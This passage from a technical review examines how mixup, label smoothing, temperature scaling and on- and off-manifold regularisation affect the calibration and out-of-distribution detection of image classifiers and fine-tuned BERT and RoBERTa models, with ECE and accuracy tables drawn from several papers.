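Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of all training inputs and labels, $\bar\lambda$ is the average larger weight, and both noise terms have mean zero. Mixup pulls every input and label towards the training average. With three balanced classes and $\bar\lambda = 0.84$, the label becomes 89.3% for the correct class and 5.3% for each of the others, which is label smoothing at 0.107.

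Mixup also shrinks the training inputs toward their average, so a real input at test time lies further from the average than the inputs the model trained on. If the model's probabilities continued along the same straight line, its confidence would return to 100%. Carratino and colleagues recommend shrinking test inputs in the same way. This takes one line of code and improved accuracy and calibration in their experiments.

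### Early results on images and text

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to study how mixup affects calibration. They trained image classifiers on five datasets and small text classifiers on three. The text classifiers started from pre-trained word embeddings, and mixup blended the texts at the embedding layer. Mixup lowered ECE on all three text datasets and generally on the image datasets. The best values of $\alpha$ for images were between 0.2 and 0.4. Higher values raised ECE again because the models became underconfident.

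They also tested whether the extra variety of inputs was enough by blending the images as usual but giving each blend the full label of the nearer example. Most of the calibration benefit disappeared, and they concluded that the soft labels are an important part of the method. Later results make that conclusion less clear-cut. In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023) tested another version that blends only the inputs, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It lowered ECE from 3.65 to between 1.9 and 2.7, depending on $\alpha$. Full mixup gave 2.0 at $\alpha = 0.1$ but 12.3 at $\alpha = 1$.

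Thulasidasan and colleagues measured how well a model's confidence separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Mixup raised the score from 80.6 to 83.3 when the unfamiliar images were photographs of classes absent from training, and from 73.3 to 95.9 when they were random noise. Desai and Durrett tested a different problem, out-of-domain classification, in which the correct answer is still one of the labels the model can choose.

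Zhang and Vaidya's experiments are closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They trained BERT-base on film reviews (IMDb), news topics (AGNews), grammatical acceptability (CoLA), inference (RTE) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The table gives the accuracy (for CoLA, a correlation score) and then the ECE, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Standard | Embeddings | Manifold | Sentence vector |
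|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 25,000 examples | 91.8 / 7.7 | 92.1 / 6.8 | 91.8 / 4.4 | 92.0 / 5.8 |
| IMDb, 32 examples | 68.2 / 29.0 | 70.8 / 8.9 | 72.3 / 3.4 | 69.6 / 21.0 |
| AGNews, 120,000 examples | 93.7 / 5.0 | 93.8 / 4.1 | 93.7 / 3.0 | 93.7 / 4.3 |
| AGNews, 32 examples | 81.9 / 9.9 | 82.9 / 6.2 | 82.3 / 4.8 | 83.4 / 7.2 |
| CoLA | 52.5 / 11.5 | 50.8 / 10.1 | 51.0 / 9.0 | 52.8 / 9.7 |
| RTE | 63.8 / 27.6 | – | – | 63.8 / 20.8 |
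| BoolQ | 73.4 / 24.8 | – | – | 73.1 / 21.8 |

Mixup lowered ECE in every case, and manifold mixup, where tested, lowered it most. The improvement was largest on IMDb with 32 examples, where ECE fell from 29.0 to 3.4 and accuracy rose by four points. On the full datasets, accuracy hardly changed.

Zhang and Vaidya suggest that blending token by token suits tasks where individual words reveal the answer, but does harm where grammar matters. The drop in CoLA score from 52.5 to 50.8 fits this explanation, but it is less than twice its standard error. Their baseline may also have made mixup look better than it would in normal use, because they trained for five or ten passes through the data, and longer training usually makes a model more overconfident. The tests of Bayesian attention belief networks used at most three passes. Zhang and Vaidya did not test on new domains or compare mixup with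 temperature scaling.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, worked out when mixup should help in a case simple enough for exact analysis. There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each input is a list of $p$ numbers, drawn from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the class:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*, \sigma^2 I).$$

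The classifier estimates the unknown centre $\theta^*$ from $n$ training examples by taking an average. It then predicts the class from the sign of $\hat\theta^T x$ and computes the probability of class 1:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i y_i, \qquad P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2\hat\theta^T x/\sigma^2)}.$$

These probabilities would be exactly right if $\hat\theta$ equalled $\theta^*$. But the estimate picks up a little noise in each of the $p$ dimensions, and the noise makes it too long. The logits end up too large by a factor of about

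$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}.$$

The classifier is therefore overconfident when it has many dimensions and few examples. Mixup shrinks $\hat\theta$, which shrinks every logit. For large $n$, mixup multiplies the logits by $(1+\alpha)/(1+2\alpha)$, which is 0.78 at $\alpha = 0.4$.

Suppose $\sigma$ and the length of $\theta^*$ are both 1. If there are as many dimensions as examples, the logits are twice as large as they should be, and mixup reduces the factor to 1.56. If there are 100 examples per dimension, the logits are only 1% too large without mixup. Mixup makes them 21% too small, so the classifier becomes underconfident.

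The theorems generalize this pattern. Some choice of the Beta distribution lowers ECE when $p/n$ lies in a certain range, but any fixed choice raises it when $p/n$ is close enough to zero. In experiments with image classifiers of different sizes, mixup likewise lowered ECE in wide and deep networks and sometimes raised it in small ones.

Another theorem covers new domains, where the centre moves from $\theta^*$ to $\theta'$. Mixup still lowers ECE if

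$$(\theta'-\theta^*)^T\theta^* \le \frac{p}{2n}.$$

This condition restricts only shifts that move the classes further apart along $\theta^*$, although Zhang, Deng and colleagues describe it as a limit on the size of the shift. A shift that brings the classes closer always satisfies it, which makes sense because the classes are then harder to tell apart and the classifier is more overconfident than before.

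In this simple case, however, mixup multiplies all logits by the same number, just as temperature scaling does with a temperature of 1.29. The theory thus explains how mixup can reduce overconfidence, but gives no reason to prefer mixup to temperature scaling.

It is also unclear which number should count as $p$ in a fine-tuned language model. BERT-base has about 200 parameters per SNLI training example, which suggests that mixup should help. But its sentence vector has only 768 entries, or 0.0014 per example, which suggests that blending sentence vectors should do harm. With 32 training examples, the vector has 24 entries per example, which fits Zhang and Vaidya's finding that mixup reduced ECE most when data were scarce.

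### Harder to calibrate afterwards

*On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reported cases in which mixup made calibration worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, traced the conflicting results to the choice of $\alpha$. They also argued that a fair comparison should apply temperature scaling to every model. The table gives the ECE they measured for a 50-layer image classifier before and after scaling, with the temperature fitted on held-out images from the same dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the other three datasets contain small photographs in 10, 100 and 200 classes.

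| Dataset | Standard | Mixup, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Mixup, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.67 / 0.87 | 1.89 / 1.03 | 9.48 / 1.21 | 13.7 / 1.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.99 / 0.79 | 2.22 / 1.07 | 6.25 / 1.15 | 11.5 / 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.5 / 2.41 | 6.63 / 1.87 | 3.89 / 2.63 | 7.44 / 2.66 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.5 / 1.23 | 7.51 / 1.28 | 3.92 / 1.46 | 7.44 / 1.65 |

Before scaling, mixup with a suitable $\alpha$ has lower ECE than standard training on every dataset, though the best $\alpha$ varies by dataset. After scaling, standard training usually has the lower ECE. Across four network sizes, mixup was worse in 39 of 48 comparisons, but never by more than 1.1 points. At $\alpha = 0.1$, mixup remained better on CIFAR-100 for all four networks.

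Wang and colleagues blame the softened labels, which act as a penalty on confidence. To test this, they trained with separate parts of mixup. On CIFAR-100, the 50-layer network's ECE after scaling was 4.86 when they only shrank the inputs and labels towards their averages, and 4.55 when they mixed only the labels. It was much lower in two versions that kept the original labels, at 2.10 when they mixed only the inputs and 1.82 when they mixed only examples of the same class. But these two versions lost most or all of mixup's accuracy gain, with accuracies of 74.5% and 72.9%, compared with 73.9% for standard training and 77.8% for full mixup.

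In the theory, the penalty only multiplies every logit by the same number, so temperature scaling could reverse it. In a real network, soft targets probably also reduce the difference in confidence between easy and hard examples, which a single temperature cannot restore.

The objection is strongest when the user has labelled data from the domain where the model will be used. In a new domain, the model's confidence before correction matters more, and a temperature fitted on the original domain could undo the benefit of mixup. If mixup has made the model underconfident on the original domain, the fitted temperature will be below 1 and will raise the model's confidence on all text, including text where it was already too high.

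### Mixup inference in training

Wang and colleagues' alternative, mixup inference in training (MIT), keeps the blended inputs but goes back to the original labels. The program blends the same two examples $a$ and $b$ twice, with a weight $\lambda_1$ above one half and a weight $\lambda_2$ below it. The network produces logits $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the two blends. If blending the inputs blends the logits in the same proportions, then

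$$f_1 = \lambda_1 z_a + (1-\lambda_1)z_b, \qquad f_2 = \lambda_2 z_a + (1-\lambda_2)z_b.$$

These are two equations with two unknowns, so the program can solve for the logits of the original examples:

$$z_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)f_1 - (1-\lambda_1)f_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}, \qquad z_b = \frac{\lambda_1 f_2 - \lambda_2 f_1}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

The published version of the second formula has $f_1$ and $f_2$ the wrong way round.

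For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.3 might give logits of 2.8 and −0.2 for one answer. The formulas then recover logits of 4 for the first example and −2 for the second. The program computes the ordinary cross-entropy loss on these recovered logits, with a target of 100% for each example's correct answer.

Real networks are only roughly linear, so the recovered logits contain errors, and dividing by a small $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ magnifies them. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the two weights from opposite halves of the range, and in some versions force them to differ by more than one half. MIT-L separates the examples only at the last layer, while MIT-A also separates them after each block of layers and then blends them again with new weights.

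In their tests, MIT-A with the larger gap between weights had a lower average ECE after temperature scaling than standard training on all four datasets, by 0.04 to 0.53 points, and its average accuracy was 0.4 to 3.4 points higher. Plain mixup at $\alpha = 1$ raised the average ECE after scaling on all four datasets and lowered average accuracy on two.

### Blends that land on another class

Soft labels can also be wrong. In natural language inference, a blend halfway between an "implies" pair and a "contradicts" pair might land among the representations of pairs that do neither. Its label would then give 50% to each wrong answer and 0% to the right one. This overlap between a blend and real examples of another class is called manifold intrusion. Thulasidasan and colleagues link it to the underconfidence they saw at high $\alpha$, where more blends are near 50/50 and so lie furthest from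 any real example.

Bouniot and colleagues argue that the risk grows with the distance between the two examples. For a blend of examples from two classes, they give a lower bound on the probability that the leading answer in the mixed label is wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong label}) \ge \frac{D}{R} \times (\text{the smaller of the two weights}).$$

$D$ is the distance between the two classes and $R$ is the size of the whole input space. As stated, the bound cannot hold in every case, because if the true boundary runs exactly halfway between two examples, the label with the larger weight is always right, however far apart the examples are.

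Their experiments are better evidence for the general idea. They blended 10,000 pairs of test images and gave the blends to a classifier trained without mixup. The further apart the two images were, the less often the classifier predicted either of their labels. In a second experiment, mixing only the closer half of the pairs in each batch gave better calibration than mixing only the more distant half. But restricting the pairs too much reduced accuracy because it left too little variety.

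Their solution is to keep all the pairs and let the distance determine how strongly to blend them. The program divides the squared distance between two embeddings by the average for the batch to get a relative distance $\bar{d}$. It then draws $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution with parameters $(\tau, \tau)$, where

$$\tau = \tau_{\max}\exp\left(-\frac{\bar{d}-1}{2\tau_{\text{std}}^2}\right).$$

With the default settings, $\tau_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau_{\text{std}} = 0.25$, a pair at the average distance has a $\tau$ of 1, and the larger of its two mixing weights averages 75%. At a relative distance of 0.8, $\tau$ is about 5 and the larger weight averages 62%. At 1.2, $\tau$ is about 0.2 and the larger weight averages 90%. Examples of different classes tend to be further apart, so mixing distant pairs less probably also reduces the confidence penalty.

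The next table gives ECE for a 101-layer image classifier, averaged over four runs. The first two result columns show ECE before and after temperature scaling. The last two show ECE on corrupted versions of the test images, without scaling.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.30 / 0.58 | 14.33 / 1.82 | 21.80 | 31.97 |
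| Plain mixup | 2.20 / 1.47 | 5.77 / 2.58 | 14.25 | 17.73 |
| Manifold mixup | 2.13 / 1.57 | 5.34 / 3.07 | 14.14 | 16.48 |
| MIT-A | 2.30 / 0.93 | 9.55 / 2.39 | 15.46 | 23.00 |
| Similarity-dependent mixup | 2.20 / 0.47 | 2.23 / 1.11 | 6.87 | 9.90 |

These results support Wang and colleagues' objection to plain mixup, since standard training has a lower ECE than plain mixup after scaling. But they also cast doubt on MIT-A, which does worse than standard training after scaling on both datasets. On corrupted images, plain mixup lowers ECE by 35% and 45%, and MIT-A, which has no confidence penalty, does less well. A confidence penalty can therefore help when a model is badly overconfident.

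Similarity-dependent mixup had the lowest ECE after scaling and on corrupted images, where it also raised accuracy by about seven points over standard training. But its ECE was slightly higher than plain mixup's on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of familiar objects. On that dataset, a 50-layer network had an ECE of 24.8 with standard training, 19.2 with plain mixup and 19.9 with similarity-dependent mixup.

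Other researchers change the labels or the blends themselves. In *RankMixup*, Noh, Park and colleagues (2023) train the model on the order of its confidences instead of on mixed labels, which may be inaccurate. When Bouniot and colleagues tested this method on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the model's ECE was 31.0, almost the same as with standard training.

In *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) attribute mixup's calibration failures mainly to unrealistic blends. They use an image generator to create realistic pictures that combine features of two classes, then estimate each picture's label with a separate model that compares it with typical examples of each class. They report better calibration than earlier methods. A text version would need to generate a natural sentence that lies between two answers and estimate how likely each answer is.

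## Mixup combined with a penalty on confidence far from the training data

Blends can also stay realistic if they barely differ from real text. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) move each training example a very short way towards a partner. They also create artificial examples intended to lie outside the training data, and train the model to be unsure about them. They call the two parts of the method on-manifold and off-manifold regularisation, where the data manifold is the region that realistic inputs occupy.

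The training objective adds both parts to the ordinary cross-entropy loss $\ell$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(g(f(x)),\,y)\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{on}} R_{\text{on}} + \lambda_{\text{off}} R_{\text{off}}$$

Here $x$ is the text's embeddings, $f$ is BERT, which turns them into features, and $g$ is the output layer. Kong and colleagues set both weights to 1.

### Examples close to the training data

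For each training example, the program picks a random partner $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ from the same batch. It then looks for a nearby input whose features are as close as possible to the partner's, and moves the label a tenth of the way:

$$x' = \underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \delta_{\text{on}}}{\arg\min}\; D\bigl(f(x'), f(\tilde{x})\bigr), \qquad y' = (1-\delta_y)\,y + \delta_y\,\tilde{y}, \quad \delta_y = 0.1.$$

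The constraint prevents any number in the embeddings from changing by more than $\delta_{\text{on}}$, which is 0.0001 by default. $D$ is the cosine distance, but the published formula for it gives cosine similarity, which is highest for similar features. Minimising that would move the example away from its partner, so Kong and colleagues presumably minimise one minus this value.

The program approximates the search with a single step. It adds a little random noise to every number, computes whether raising each number would increase the distance between the features, and moves each one by 0.0001 in the direction that reduces it. Suppose a number starts at 0.3 and the noise makes it 0.30006. If lowering the number reduces the distance, the step takes it to 0.29996. If the step had taken it below 0.2999, the program would have set it to 0.2999.

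$R_{\text{on}}$ is the average KL divergence between the blended label and the model's prediction for $x'$. Unlike in plain mixup, the label changes by 10% however little the input changes. If the input barely changes, the model in effect trains on the same text twice, once with a target of 100% and once with a target of 90%, which is close to label smoothing at 0.05.

### Examples away from the training data

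The off-manifold examples start from the same training texts, but the program moves them in the direction that most increases the loss:

$$x'' = \underset{\lVert x''-x\rVert_\infty = \delta_{\text{off}}}{\arg\max}\; \ell\bigl(g(f(x'')),\,y\bigr), \qquad R_{\text{off}} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(g(f(x'')))\bigr].$$

It again takes one step from a random start, with $\delta_{\text{off}} = 0.001$. $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. Minimising $R_{\text{off}}$ therefore pushes the model towards a uniform prediction on these examples.

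Kong and colleagues cite earlier research which found that this direction leads off the data manifold. But each artificial example is still a training text with slightly altered embeddings, while text on an unfamiliar subject combines ordinary word embeddings in new ways. Whether low confidence on the artificial examples carries over to such text therefore has to be tested.

If the step is too small, the artificial examples nearly coincide with real ones, and the model becomes underconfident on ordinary text. If the step is too large, the penalty has little effect on text unlike the training data.

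Kong and colleagues do not report training times, but their algorithm allows a rough estimate of the computation required. For every training example, the network processes five inputs instead of one: two to construct the artificial examples, and three (the original and both artificial examples) to compute the loss. Each input also needs a backward pass to compute gradients. Training therefore takes roughly four to five times as much computation as standard fine-tuning, whereas plain mixup adds almost none. The method adds no computation at prediction time.

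### Tests on topic classification

Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to classify texts by topic. They used posts from 20 online discussion groups (20NG), scientific articles from Web of Science (WOS) and questions from Yahoo! Answers. They used two versions of each dataset, one with all topics in the training data and one with some left out. They then tested how well each model recognised out-of-distribution text, meaning text that fits none of the topics it was trained on.

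| Training data | Topics | Training examples | Foreign test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20NG-15 | 15 | 7,010 | Posts on the other 5 topics |
| 20NG | 20 | 9,051 | Film reviews (SST-2) |
| WOS-100 | 100 | 16,794 | Articles on the other 34 topics |
| WOS | 134 | 22,552 | News (AGNews) |
| Yahoo-8 | 8 | 16,000 | Questions on the other 2 topics |
| Yahoo | 10 | 20,000 | Business reviews (Yelp) |

To detect foreign text, the program flags every text with a confidence below some threshold. The F1 score summarises how well this works, by combining the share of flagged texts that are foreign with the share of foreign texts that it flags. Kong and colleagues average F1 over 50 thresholds up to a maximum $\tau$:

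$$\text{NBAUCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} F_1\!\left(\frac{\tau i}{50}\right)$$

They mainly use $\tau = 0.5$ and compute a similar score for detecting the model's own errors on familiar topics. The table gives averages over the datasets, calculated from their results for five runs on each. Higher detection scores are better.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Error detection | Foreign text, unseen topics | Foreign text, other datasets |
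|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 79.8 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 11.4 | 28.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 79.8 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 | 35.4 |
| Dropout sampling | 79.9 | 6.1 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 31.5 |
| Label smoothing | 79.9 | 4.7 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 39.8 |
| Entropy penalty on training data | 79.9 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 42.4 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 80.0 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 11.3 | 34.0 |
| Plain mixup | 79.9 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.8 | 36.6 |
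| Manifold mixup | 79.8 | 6.5 | 10.4 | 12.2 | 33.3 |
| Both regularisers | 79.8 | 3.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 54.8 |

Virtual adversarial training makes the model's predictions more stable under small changes to the input. The entropy penalty discourages confident predictions on the training data themselves.

Kong and colleagues' method has the best detection scores on all six datasets and the lowest ECE on five. The exception is Yahoo, where its ECE is 3.42 and the entropy penalty's is 2.96. Average accuracy is practically unchanged, although accuracy fell by about 0.3 points on both versions of WOS. The method's ECE is on average one point lower than the entropy penalty's, but the entropy penalty needs no extra passes through the network.

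As in Zhang and Vaidya's tests, the standard model was probably more overconfident than usual because it was trained for so long, up to ten passes through the data (five on Yahoo). The significance tests are also hard to interpret. Kong and colleagues give a significance level of 0.5, at which half of all chance differences would count as significant. This is probably a misprint for 0.05, but with five runs per dataset, a two-sided version of their test could not reach that level, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.0625.

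The detection score rewards low confidence as well as good separation. Suppose a model gives all foreign text 60% confidence and all familiar text 99%. A threshold of 80% would separate them perfectly, but with $\tau = 0.5$ the model would score zero. Kong and colleagues prefer this measure because they think users should not need an unusually high threshold. When they average over thresholds up to 1, their method still has the highest score on every dataset, but its average improvement in error detection over standard fine-tuning falls from 89% to 22%.

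### Separating the two regularisers

Kong and colleagues also trained with each regulariser alone on the two versions of 20NG. They tried several values of $\delta_{\text{on}}$ for the on-manifold regulariser.

| Training | 20NG-15 accuracy | 20NG-15 ECE | 20NG-15 foreign text | 20NG accuracy | 20NG ECE | 20NG foreign text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.42 | 9.24 | 2.66 | 84.55 | 11.61 | 21.65 |
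| Off-manifold only | 86.48 | 6.51 | 6.22 | 83.90 | 7.98 | 55.40 |
| On-manifold only, 0.01 | 88.73 | 2.77 | 7.94 | 85.60 | 5.00 | 35.80 |
| On-manifold only, 0.001 | 88.29 | 3.52 | 7.39 | 85.69 | 4.43 | 38.00 |
| On-manifold only, 0.0001 | 87.93 | 4.48 | 5.33 | 85.12 | 6.76 | 43.87 |
| On-manifold only, 0.00001 | 87.61 | 4.69 | 3.83 | 85.39 | 6.35 | 35.70 |
| Both, 0.0001 | 87.44 | 3.69 | 9.69 | 84.53 | 4.43 | 63.92 |

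The off-manifold penalty mainly helps detect text from another dataset. Used alone, it raises the score for detecting film reviews from 21.65 to 55.40, but it lowers accuracy by 0.9 points on 20NG-15 and 0.7 on 20NG.

The on-manifold regulariser alone calibrates at least as well on familiar topics as the full method, if its step is large enough. On 20NG-15, a step of 0.01 gives a lower ECE and 1.3 points more accuracy than the full method. On 20NG, a step of 0.001 gives the same ECE and 1.2 points more accuracy. A developer who expects no text unlike the training data could therefore leave out the off-manifold regulariser.

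At the default step of 0.0001, the on-manifold part alone has an ECE of 4.48 on 20NG-15 and 6.76 on 20NG, compared with 4.35 and 6.15 for label smoothing. This supports the suspicion that such small steps mostly smooth the labels. The lower ECE with larger steps suggests that moving the inputs also helps. But a step of 0.01 is ten times longer than the step meant to take examples off the manifold, so the direction of the step must matter more than its length.

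### Foreign text and new domains

Kong and colleagues define good calibration on out-of-distribution data as a uniform prediction, which gives each of $K$ answers a probability of $1/K$. This definition suits text that fits none of the answers. For example, if a topic classifier receives a film review that fits none of its 20 topics, a confidence of 5% lets the user see that something is wrong.

Text from a new domain still has a correct label among the model's possible answers, so the model's confidence should remain high if its accuracy does. The accuracies that Desai and Durrett measured show how poorly calibrated a uniform prediction would be on such text. The table assumes that the model keeps its answers but gives each one a probability only just above the alternatives.

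| Out-of-domain test set | Near-uniform confidence | BERT ECE, standard | BERT ECE, near-uniform | RoBERTa ECE, standard | RoBERTa ECE, near-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 33.3% | 7.0 | 40.2 | 3.6 | 45.5 |
| TwitterPPDB | 50% | 8.5 | 37.6 | 9.6 | 36.7 |
| HellaSWAG | 25% | 12.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 16.7 |

Near-uniform predictions would reduce ECE only for BERT on HellaSWAG, where its accuracy is close to chance. On TwitterPPDB, RoBERTa's confidence would need to fall by about ten points to be calibrated, but a uniform prediction would lower it by 46.

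All six of Kong and colleagues' out-of-distribution tests use text that belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. None of them tests the same task in a new domain, so we can't tell from them whether the method would improve the out-of-domain ECE of a model like RoBERTa, though Park and Caragea describe the tests as out-of-domain. Park and Caragea also object that the method relies only on distances between features.

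*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) tests unseen classes, which it calls semantic shift, separately from new domains, which it calls background shift. RoBERTa trained on film reviews was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews. Its confidence separated the two sources with a score of only 57.5 out of 100, where chance would give 50. Confidence therefore failed to detect the new domain, but a model that is equally accurate on both sources should be about equally confident on both. The score was 78.9 when the out-of-distribution texts were news stories on unseen topics.

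Training for one goal can harm the other. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, derive a lower bound on a classifier's cross-entropy loss on familiar classes under changed conditions:

$$\text{loss} \ge C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{\text{reg}} - \ln K\bigr]^{1/2} - 2d$$

$L_{\text{reg}}$ is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the prediction on foreign inputs. It reaches its minimum, $\ln K$, when the prediction is uniform. $C$ is a constant, and $d$ measures how differently classifiers can behave on foreign inputs and on changed inputs from familiar classes. The bound rises as predictions on foreign inputs approach uniform, but it only matters when $d$ is small, meaning that a classifier can hardly treat the two kinds of input differently. In the paper's image experiments, some leading detection methods lost about 15% accuracy under slight noise.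 The paper proposes a training method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty, and reports that it avoids this loss.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) later found the same conflict in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained an image classifier to make uniform predictions on unrelated images. The classifier became better at detecting most kinds of unrelated images, but its accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. They advise developers to choose deliberately between detecting unfamiliar data and performing well on it. The off-manifold penalty may do less harm because it uses altered training texts instead of real unrelated data, but the only direct evidence is a small drop in accuracy on 20NG.

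The boundary between the goals is not always clear. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that a change in conditions can destroy the information needed to answer, and the input should then be flagged even though its class is familiar. But researchers often treat every new domain as something to detect. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library for measuring uncertainty, counts sentiment analysis outside film reviews as "near-OOD", regardless of whether the model still answers correctly there.

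A separate detector can avoid much of the conflict. In the 2021 tests on film and Yelp reviews, a language model that measured how unusual the wording was separated the sources with a score of 98.7. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) reports scores of 98.8 and 99.9 for two detectors that use the hidden features of a BERT model trained on 20NG, compared with 93.7 for the model's own confidence. Such detectors do not change the model's answer probabilities, so a developer can calibrate those for the task and use the detector to find text from outside it.

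## Mixup that chooses which examples to combine

Park and Caragea tested plain mixup at the embedding layer and manifold mixup at the last layer on a familiar task in a new domain, which Kong and colleagues had not done for their method. Both usually made BERT and RoBERTa less accurate, and plain mixup made calibration much worse on MNLI. To address this, Park and Caragea proposed guided mixup, which selects each example's partner instead of pairing examples at random.

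### Plain and manifold mixup on the six datasets

The experiments use Desai and Durrett's data split and settings, with $\alpha = 0.4$, at most three passes through the data and five runs per result. Each cell in the first table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling. The standard fine-tuning figures are the published ones.

| Test set | BERT, standard | BERT, plain | BERT, manifold | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, manifold |
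|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 / 1.14 | 7.73 / 3.18 | 3.17 / 1.77 | 1.93 / 0.84 | 7.67 / 4.51 | 7.32 / 4.56 |
| QQP | 2.71 / 0.97 | 9.04 / 3.36 | 8.55 / 6.11 | 2.33 / 0.88 | 3.41 / 1.64 | 3.54 / 5.05 |
| SWAG | 2.49 / 0.85 | 7.08 / 2.08 | 5.18 / 1.09 | 1.76 / 0.76 | 3.60 / 1.03 | 1.68 / 0.96 |
| MNLI | 7.03 / 3.61 | 19.51 / 3.56 | 12.92 / 2.34 | 3.62 / 1.46 | 16.85 / 5.65 | 19.78 / 7.65 |
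| TwitterPPDB | 8.51 / 7.15 | 11.70 / 5.03 | 12.10 / 7.98 | 9.55 / 7.86 | 11.03 / 5.41 | 7.18 / 8.76 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 / 12.83 | 10.93 / 4.24 | 9.82 / 5.12 | 11.93 / 11.22 | 7.02 / 3.90 | 5.63 / 3.43 |

Accuracy, in per cent:

| Test set | BERT, standard | BERT, plain | BERT, manifold | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.04 | 88.82 | 86.40 | 91.23 | 90.59 | 90.30 |
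| QQP | 90.27 | 89.12 | 89.37 | 91.11 | 89.20 | 89.47 |
| SWAG | 79.40 | 74.98 | 76.96 | 82.45 | 79.91 | 73.79 |
| MNLI | 73.52 | 69.19 | 66.61 | 78.79 | 75.74 | 73.69 |
| TwitterPPDB | 87.63 | 87.45 | 86.51 | 86.72 | 84.74 | 86.04 |
| HellaSWAG | 34.48 | 33.22 | 34.57 | 41.68 | 40.92 | 41.60 |

Plain mixup lowered accuracy in all twelve cases and raised ECE in all but the two on HellaSWAG. On MNLI, BERT's ECE nearly tripled and RoBERTa's more than quadrupled.

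Temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration. It reduced BERT's ECE on MNLI to 3.56, about the same as for a standard model after scaling, but RoBERTa's was still 5.65, compared with 1.46 for the standard model. On TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG, both models had a lower ECE with plain mixup and scaling than with scaling alone. In-domain, scaling alone gave a lower ECE on every dataset, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that mixup usually makes a model harder to calibrate afterwards. Scaling cannot recover the lost accuracy, such as BERT's four points on MNLI.

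Zhang and Vaidya found that mixup lowered BERT's ECE. Their standard models started with an ECE of at least 5, whereas Desai and Durrett's started below 3 in-domain, which left much less overconfidence for mixup to remove.

### Whether plain mixup made the models over- or underconfident

Mixup's soft labels penalise confidence, so the models may have become underconfident. ECE cannot confirm this, and Park and Caragea do not publish average confidences, calibration plots or fitted temperatures. A fitted temperature alone would almost be enough to confirm or rule out underconfidence.

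The published accuracy and ECE limit what the average confidence could be. It equals accuracy plus ECE if all of the error is overconfidence, and accuracy minus ECE if all of it is underconfidence. The last column assumes that the standard models were overconfident.

| Model and test set | Plain mixup, if overconfident | Plain mixup, if underconfident | Standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 88.7% | 49.7% | 80.6% |
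| BERT, TwitterPPDB | 99.2% | 75.8% | 96.1% |
| BERT, HellaSWAG | 44.2% | 22.3% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 92.6% | 58.9% | 82.4% |
| RoBERTa, TwitterPPDB | 95.8% | 73.7% | 96.3% |
| RoBERTa, HellaSWAG | 47.9% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

BERT cannot have been underconfident throughout on HellaSWAG. That would require an average confidence of 22.3%, but the most probable of four answers always has a probability of at least 25%.

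The MNLI results after temperature scaling also fit overconfidence better than underconfidence for both BERT and RoBERTa with plain mixup. This comparison assumes that all predictions on a dataset have the same confidence and that the wrong answers share the remaining probability equally. For standard BERT, a temperature that corrects SNLI would leave an error of 3.5 points on MNLI under these assumptions, close to the measured 3.61. For BERT with plain mixup, the same calculation gives 7.6 points if the model was overconfident on both datasets and 14.6 if it was underconfident on both, while the measured ECE was 3.56. For RoBERTa with plain mixup, the two predictions are 3.2 and 9.4, and the measured ECE was 5.65.

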